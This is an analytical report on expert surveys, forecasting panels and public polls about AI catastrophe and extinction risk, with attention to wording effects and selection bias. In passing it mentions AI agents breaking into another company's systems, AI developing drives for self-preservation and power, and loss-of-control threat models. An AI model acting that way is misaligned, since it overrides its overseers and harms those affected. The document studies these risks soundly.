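Participants divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For this question they had to assume that someone eventually builds AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people. Each participant also received, at random, one of three direct questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

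| What people estimated | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming AI that outperforms people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The last question is about one way the event in the second could happen, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median answer was twice as high. The four-point gap between 47% and 51% could be chance with groups of this size, and medians jump because people answer in round numbers. But even equal answers would mean either that researchers see loss of control as almost the only route to extinction, or that naming a cause makes extinction easier to imagine.

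The averages are more clearly inconsistent. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), participants gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9%, assuming very powerful AI. The broadest direct question, which asked about extinction or disempowerment without that assumption, averaged 16.2%. The first figure should be at least as high as the second. Some participants may have counted disempowerment as bad rather than extremely bad. If they did not, asking about extinction directly nearly doubled the average.

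Wording had an even larger effect on predictions of when AI will outperform people. Participants gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

A different set of questions from the same survey comes much closer to the University College London results. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the leading five:

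| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

A catastrophe from a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share of researchers who answered "extreme". AI systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing people's role in decisions ranked tenth. Researchers in this survey, which is best known for its extinction estimates, were more concerned about misinformation than about AI escaping human control. Grace and colleagues note that researchers' concern could reflect likelihood, severity or both.

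Most participants (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues cite Bao and others' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

Researchers doubted one step in the usual argument for loss of control, that AI systems would take actions to gain power. Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and this was the only one to which the median participant gave less than an even chance.

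### Were the questions leading?

Several researchers objected to the survey in early 2024, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and focused on how much to worry, rather than on the careful analysis of each risk that he considered necessary. He also objected to having to assume that machines will outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations that campaign on existential risk.

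The complaint about the assumption is the easiest to check. Only some questions contained it, and the direct questions about extinction produced higher estimates without it. Asking about extinction at all may also make it seem more likely. That is harder to rule out because every wording in the survey mentions extinction, so comparing them can't show how people would answer unprompted.

Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because the subject annoyed them. Half of the participants rated everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. Most of the funding went on paying participants about $50 each, to get answers from people who weren't already interested.

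Grace's best evidence is that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Activists can't be responsible for the headline result if it stays the same without them. But it is hard to read 5% as an expert estimate when people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer. AI Impacts doesn't present it as a reliable forecast. Grace claims only that the numbers disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

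Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey at a Harvard event that used nearly the same question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk. Margaret Mitchell, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected milder selection bias in the AI Impacts survey. She told Scientific American that it probably attracted junior people and those keen to have their voices heard, and that it left out AI ethics conferences.

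Another worry is that people who aren't used to small probabilities write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. In one earlier study, members of the public gave estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace answers that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. That seems right for most participants, but it doesn't show that those who wrote 5% had a good way to distinguish it from 2%. In 2019, a different team asked machine-learning researchers to divide their points among the same five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

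Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and that it is unclear what kind of disaster they have in mind. Some participants wrote about outcomes other than extinction. This is close to van Erven's objection. A respondent who answers "10%" gives no more of a threat model than one who answers "malicious use".

She also criticises the University College London survey for its 4% response rate, against 15% for her own, and for discarding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because her 15% counts everyone who entered any answer. The closest equivalent for the other survey is 7.6%. Her rate is still higher when only people who finished are counted, at about 14% against 5%. AI Impacts also compared participants with people who hadn't responded. Women, for example, took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme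 outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and expect some bias towards people interested in such questions.

The AI Impacts figures are now three years old. Grace ran another wave in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts described its results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relied on the 2023 wave. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even as AI's abilities grew. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, although ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

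### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such different estimates. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the study.

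Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field looked at which answers went together and describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

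Researchers lean toward these views more than they divide into camps. Field's diagram of linked beliefs includes correlations as low as 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

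Field also asked how well people knew terms from AI safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. He states in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but his detailed results show that this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more, since the 63% includes people who knew the name.

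People who knew less about these ideas were less concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people can always turn a misbehaving system off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so 15% is about four people, and many of the 25 were probably safety researchers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks.

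A link of this kind probably does exist, since AI Impacts found in its much larger survey that people who had thought more about AI's social effects gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if worried people read more about safety, or if people who find the arguments weak stop reading. An outsider also can't tell whether a belief is true from how familiar its believers are with the subject, since people who know many astrological terms are more likely than average to believe in astrology, just as people who know a lot of immunology are more likely to trust vaccines.

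The most concerned people in Field's sample knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that their fear comes from not knowing how the systems work. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers took a similar view, saying that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

Field ran a small test of whether information changes minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, since the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached this part of the survey. The disagreement over the off switch is at least partly about how AI systems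 behave when someone tries to stop them, which researchers can test directly.

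## What forecasters expect, and how the definition of catastrophe changes the numbers

Survey answers about "extinction or disempowerment" are hard to compare because each respondent has to decide what would count. Forecasting projects try to avoid this by defining events precisely enough that someone can later check whether they happened. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, asks experts for such forecasts about AI in roughly monthly surveys. Its experts think an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people by 2050 is more likely than not. They put the chance of one that kills at least a tenth of humanity by then between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI improves.

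*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. The institute pays participants, gives them past figures as a starting point, and ties some rewards to scoring rules under which people do best by reporting their true beliefs. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

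Many of the risk forecasts depend on how fast AI improves, so the panel asks for separate forecasts under different scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, and it does years of research in months or days.

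### The ninth survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, which covered catastrophic risk and ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it comes by 2035 and a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031.

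The public can give a lower number without being more relaxed about AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the previous survey, found that 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts. The public also expects AI to matter less by 2040, and people who think AI will have a smaller effect can reasonably expect both fewer benefits and fewer disasters.

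Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Deliberate weaponization ranks much lower here than the weapons category did in the Delphi study, partly because this panel counted cyberattacks separately, and probably also because the threshold is low. One plane crash can kill 50 people, so a cause of frequent, modest-sized accidents will rank above a cause of rare pandemics.

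The panel also forecast the probability of a far larger catastrophe, one directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With slow progress, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes the difference as roughly a five-fold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelve-fold.

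In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen before the 10% threshold was reached. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into making protective rules. Those rules would act as a barrier in the causal pathway, but this barrier depends on a smaller disaster happening before the catastrophe.

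Under rapid progress, experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% under slow progress. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. This argument is partly about classification, since one forecaster could count a nuclear war that starts with an AI system's false alarm as an AI catastrophe and another could count it as a nuclear one.

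Two further questions dealt with slower harms. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes only two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected that number to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that it reaches four or more, and a 5% chance that it reaches five or more. These figures don't show how much of the danger to democracy experts attribute to AI, because someone whose median forecast is two can also give four or more a 25% chance.

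The comparison is cleaner for cybercrime. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, or 52% more, if it is rapid. Many expected the increase to come from deception using deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. The forecasts for 2026 also differed, at $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, though the year was nearly half over. Progress between 2027 and 2030 can't affect losses in 2026, so experts must have taken the scenario as evidence of how fast AI is already moving. The gap between their slow and rapid catastrophe forecasts may likewise partly reflect other things they associate with rapid progress.

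Small details in the wording of a forecast can determine whether an event counts. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

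### Comparing the thresholds

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. All 59 allowed the organisers to publish their estimates.

| Event | Threshold | By | Group | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
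| Harm from dangerous AI capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | 2030 | 120 Delphi specialists (mean) | 21.5% |
| AI-driven harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP experts, superforecasters, public (medians) | 62%, 70%, 35% |
| AI-caused catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | LEAP experts (median) | 0.08% slow, 1% rapid |
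| AI-caused catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2050 | LEAP experts (median) | 1% slow, 5% rapid |
| AI-caused catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | LEAP experts (median) | 2% slow, 10% rapid |
| Existential catastrophe from any cause | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 59 AI safety leaders (median) | 25% |

The Delphi panel's 21.5% and LEAP's 1% or less are both forecasts of a "catastrophe" by 2030, but the two studies define the word differently. LEAP's definition requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people, which is over 800 times the Delphi death threshold. The Delphi definition can also be met without any deaths, by a financial loss or the collapse of democratic norms. One person could consistently give both answers if they thought AI had a one-in-five chance of doing $100 billion of damage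 by 2030 and almost no chance of killing 800 million people.

In the past century, several pandemics each killed over a million people, but no event killed a tenth of humanity. Even the Second World War killed only about 3%. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four pandemics with more than a million deaths: COVID, HIV/AIDS, and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Four in a hundred years implies about a one-in-three chance of another within ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 33.5%), before any adjustment for better medicine or new dangers.

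The gap is wider because the Delphi figure is a mean and the LEAP figures are medians. A few very high estimates can raise a mean without moving the median. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 2.1%. Among the safety leaders, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

Some disagreement probably remains after all this. LEAP's smaller event is the closer match to the Delphi one, since it has the same financial threshold and any event that kills a million people also meets its threshold of 50 deaths. Multiplying the experts' 62% by their one-in-four chance that the event comes by 2031 gives about 16%, though this is rough because the product of two medians needn't be the median of the products. LEAP's event can come from any use or failure of AI and has a much lower death threshold, so its probability should be well above the Delphi figure for a single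 risk, but it is somewhat lower.

The Delphi specialists may be more pessimistic, or they may have counted harms that LEAP's wording leaves out, such as damage to democracy or many small losses that add up. LEAP asked about an "event", which suggests one episode. Even in LEAP's slow scenario, cumulative reported US cybercrime losses would pass $100 billion during 2029 if losses followed straight lines between the median forecasts. Asking the same people about both definitions would distinguish between these explanations.

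### Who answers

The safety leaders' 25% is two and a half times as high as LEAP's 10%, even though it is for a more extreme outcome. Disempowerment explains some of the difference, since people can lose control of their future without dying. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

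The leaders also expect powerful AI much sooner. Their median date for AI that could automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, was 2033. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work, assuming such AI arrives this century. But among the leaders, those who gave earlier dates gave only slightly higher risk estimates.

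Selection is the obvious explanation for the rest. People who think AI is harmless rarely become leaders in AI safety. One critic described the survey as an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly for their views, give them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then poll them. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos. That may be true, but it only addresses the memos, and the choice of whom to invite matters more for the 25%.

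LEAP has a milder form of the same problem. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has long treated AI as a major risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers in the first three surveys to match the invitation list and found no meaningful change. This suggests that imbalances in the characteristics they measured had little effect on those results, but weighting can't correct for people without such ties who accepted because they were already worried.

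### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether argument could bring such groups closer to agreement. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. They could earn money by persuading one another.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance that, before 2100, a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The gap was widest on AI, where AI specialists put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, and few people changed their minds.

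Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely because no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. A sincere belief that the danger comes with later, more capable systems could also explain the difference between their short-range and long-range forecasts, but it would less easily explain why they overestimated other people's.

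The tournament was also a weaker test of persuasion than its four months of argument suggest. Participants debated in written comments, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. Of the specialists, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The two groups also differed in more than expertise, since 42% of the specialists had attended an Effective Altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

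*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a smaller follow-up from the institute, reported forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. For a somewhat less extreme outcome, the estimates were 32% and 1%. Relaxing the definition therefore raised the concerned group's estimate by 60% and the sceptics' about eightfold, which reduced the ratio between them from more than 160 to 32. At least some of the sceptics' doubt was therefore about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, rather than whether it could do terrible damage.

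### The record on rare events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than a simple rule that extends the current trend. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underestimate change in general.

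Across all 38 questions, the institute found no link between people's accuracy and how much long-run risk they saw. The specialists, who gave the higher risk estimates, did better on AI progress, but forecasting records still give no basis for choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

LEAP may not produce one soon either. If no AI catastrophe has killed a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, a forecaster who gave such a catastrophe a 1% chance will score nearly the same as one who gave it 0.08%, because they assigned probabilities of 99% and 99.92% to what happened. Yet the first forecaster thought the catastrophe about twelve times as likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

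Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how people express them. The tournament project included the experiment in which examples of rare events cut the public's extinction estimates almost a million-fold. One of the institute's staff thought specialists and superforecasters would be less affected, since they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be much larger than the difference between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios.

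### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Combining the slow and rapid forecasts into a single probability requires knowing how likely each scenario is. If rapid progress had a 20% chance and every other future had the same risk as the slow scenario, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). If rapid progress had a 60% chance, the chance of a catastrophe would be 6.8%.

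For LEAP's first report, experts estimated what percentage of the panel's members would say in 2030 that the rapid-progress scenario fitted best. The average estimate was 23%, which the report misstated as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, criticised the scenario question soon after publication, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explained the difference between a vote share and a probability.

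An expert might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then predict that 26% of the panel will choose it (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), so her answer would overstate her own belief. Other experts may have missed the distinction and given their own probability, as at least one superforecaster later admitted doing. The published average therefore probably mixes predictions of the panel's answers with experts' own probabilities.

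The institute corrected the wording. Its researchers defended the question, saying they can score it in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress "really" was rapid. Ezra Karger added that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted this but wanted the panel to ask for people's own probabilities as well, which seems right, since asking both questions would have taken little extra work. The error doesn't affect the ninth survey's catastrophe forecasts, because those assume a scenario instead of predicting one, but it does make 23% a poor weight for combining them.

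Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and because there was no slower option, respondents may have taken it as the minimum. Later events have weakened this objection for mental work, but the robots remain an open question. In the eighth survey, the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

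## What opinion polls find the public fears

Members of the public gave a lower chance of an AI disaster than LEAP's experts did, yet most tell pollsters that they worry about one. These answers are compatible because pollsters usually ask whether people are concerned, and someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster has good reason to be. Such questions are better at showing how many people worry than what they worry about most. Large majorities of Americans express concern about nearly all the dangers that pollsters ask about one at a time, but job loss comes first when people choose from a list of fears.

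### The polls of autumn 2026

Polling in September 2026 came soon after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. A researcher had also resigned from Anthropic over the danger to humanity, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). Asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Most of the rest had no opinion.

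The AP-NORC poll, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most people also gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

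In Politico's September poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity, including 17% who were "almost certain" that it could happen, while 22% saw a very small chance or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% believed AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026).

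All five polls found widespread unease, but the response people chose depended on the options offered. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing to build powerful AI for its potential benefits, and 48% chose the pause. Some of them would presumably have chosen "slow down" if it had been offered. Reuters/Ipsos asked only about slowing down, which 55% thought would be good and 13% bad.

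### Rating risks and choosing between them

The number of people who fear extinction also depends heavily on wording. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from the same month as the Quinnipiac poll, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Even the figure for liberals was well below Quinnipiac's 73% for all adults. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival. Such a system needn't end humanity, so it takes less to be concerned about one. The pollsters' methods also differ, but the polls were too close together for the news to explain much of the gap.

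Politico's "moderate" is also hard to interpret because it has no number attached. A LEAP expert who gives AI a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 might call that chance moderate or very small.

Polls that ask about one risk at a time tend to find a majority concerned, whatever the risk. In March 2026, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the effects of technology in general. Misinformation concerned 84%, personal privacy 83%, children's development 79% and government surveillance 76%. These figures are too close together to give much of a ranking. The end of the human race was lower, at 41%, although that question asked whether a technology *will* cause it.

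In May, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies are trying to encourage, and majorities chose every aim, good or bad. Replacing human workers and giving themselves more power were each chosen by 78%, scientific and medical advances by 71%, and making tasks easier by 68%. Suspicion that companies seek power is therefore as common as suspicion about jobs when a pollster brings it up.

A "helps or hurts" question separates the items better, because people can answer either way. Balara (2026) reports such a poll of voters for Fox News in April:

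| Area | AI mostly hurts | AI mostly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 63% | 13% |
| Creating jobs in the US | 56% | 21% |
| The national economy | 42% | 27% |
| People's daily lives | 38% | 33% |
| The voter's own life | 30% | 26% |

The largest survey to rank the public's fears about AI is by Anthropic (2026), an AI company, which surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, and came first in every state. Next were cognitive dependency (losing the ability to think for oneself), at 56%, and misinformation, at 52%. The fear of job loss rose with education, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI, but these results are not flattering, and only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology.

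The percentages for the three leading fears add up to 172%, so respondents must have been able to name more than one. The 64% therefore includes everyone who named job loss, whether or not it was their greatest fear.

Here is how the same risks fare under the two formats:

| Risk | Asked about on its own | Among several fears (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 64% expect fewer US jobs (YouGov, spring 2026) | 64%, first |
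| Misinformation | 84% concerned about technology's effect on it (YouGov, March 2026) | 52%, third |
| Human extinction | 73% concerned about a threat to human survival (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | Not in the top three |

It is harder to tell how highly the public ranks weapons. Respondents to Quinnipiac's forced-choice question picked people using AI to do harm far more often than autonomous agents, but that answer covers engineered viruses, deepfake scams and much else. "Malicious use", the risk AI researchers named most often in their own words, is too broad in the same way.

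In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list that included AI. Of these adults, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic, with AI ranked lower. The result may understate how many people think AI could lead to extinction, because the question had no way to record the view that AI could contribute to a nuclear war or a pandemic.

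When Pew Research Center (2025) asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in an open question, the most common kind of answer was that AI weakens human skills and relationships. Pollsters' lists of catastrophes usually leave this worry out. In the same survey, far more people thought AI would erode people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships than thought it would improve them. The worry closely matches the second fear on Anthropic's list. The Delphi panel ranked the nearest category, overreliance, well below its leading concerns, so the public seems to give it more weight than specialists do.

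People fear job losses from AI more for others than for themselves. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adults from 31 March to 2 April, and 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States. Among those with jobs, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. Respondents were also more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. For society, 46% were negative about its effects and 31% were positive, compared with 28% negative and 31% positive for their own lives.

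People who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but don't expect to lose their own may be optimistic about themselves, but the two expectations can both be right. If AI eliminates one job in five, there will be fewer jobs, and most people will still keep theirs. A poll that asks about jobs in the whole country measures how people think the economy will develop, and it can't show how many feel personally threatened.

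### The public and the experts

In 2024, Pew asked many of the same questions in surveys of more than 5,000 US adults and more than 1,000 experts who had published AI research. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with only 17% of the public (Pew Research Center, 2025). The gap was widest on work, where 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs. Experts were also less likely than the public to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (39% against 64%).

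Experts and the public largely agreed about information and elections. About two-thirds of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and only around one in ten in either group thought AI would be good for elections. But experts were much less worried than the public about employment, where their own prospects may be unusually good.

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 harms, from loss of privacy to terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did. But the two groups ranked the harms in a similar order, and both considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical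 ones, but more damaging.

Voters and experts disagreed most about misuse and extinction. Compared with experts, voters rated misuse as especially damaging and somewhat more likely, and thought existential risks were more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether voters are too alarmed by vivid subjects such as terrorism or experts are too complacent about technology they help to build.

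Separating likelihood from impact also helps to locate the disagreement, because people need to examine the causes of a harm when they disagree about its likelihood and the consequences when they disagree about its impact. In the study's statistical model, the gap between voters and experts was about twice as large for impact (0.65) as for likelihood (0.31). If the two scales are comparable, voters and experts differ more over how far the damage would spread than over whether it would start.

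Voters who thought misuse likely also tended to think geopolitical conflict likely, and those who thought geopolitical risks likely tended to think the same of catastrophic ones. Experts' likelihood ratings showed fewer correlations of this kind. Voters may be assuming, reasonably, that one disaster can lead to another, or generally worried people may give every risk a high rating.

The expert sample is weak. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 authors from three leading machine-learning conferences and offered $50 for ten minutes' work, but only 120 took part, a response rate of 1.5%. The study also predates most of the AI agents that worried people in 2026.

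*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) covered a wider range of subjects, asking 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public to rate 71 possible developments in AI. The public's average risk score was 35%, compared with the experts' 19%. For benefit, the public averaged −5% and the experts 15%. Yet the public thought the developments less likely to arrive within ten years than the experts did. This is consistent with the American voters' higher estimates, which were for harms, because people can doubt that a technology will arrive soon and still expect it to do damage when it does.

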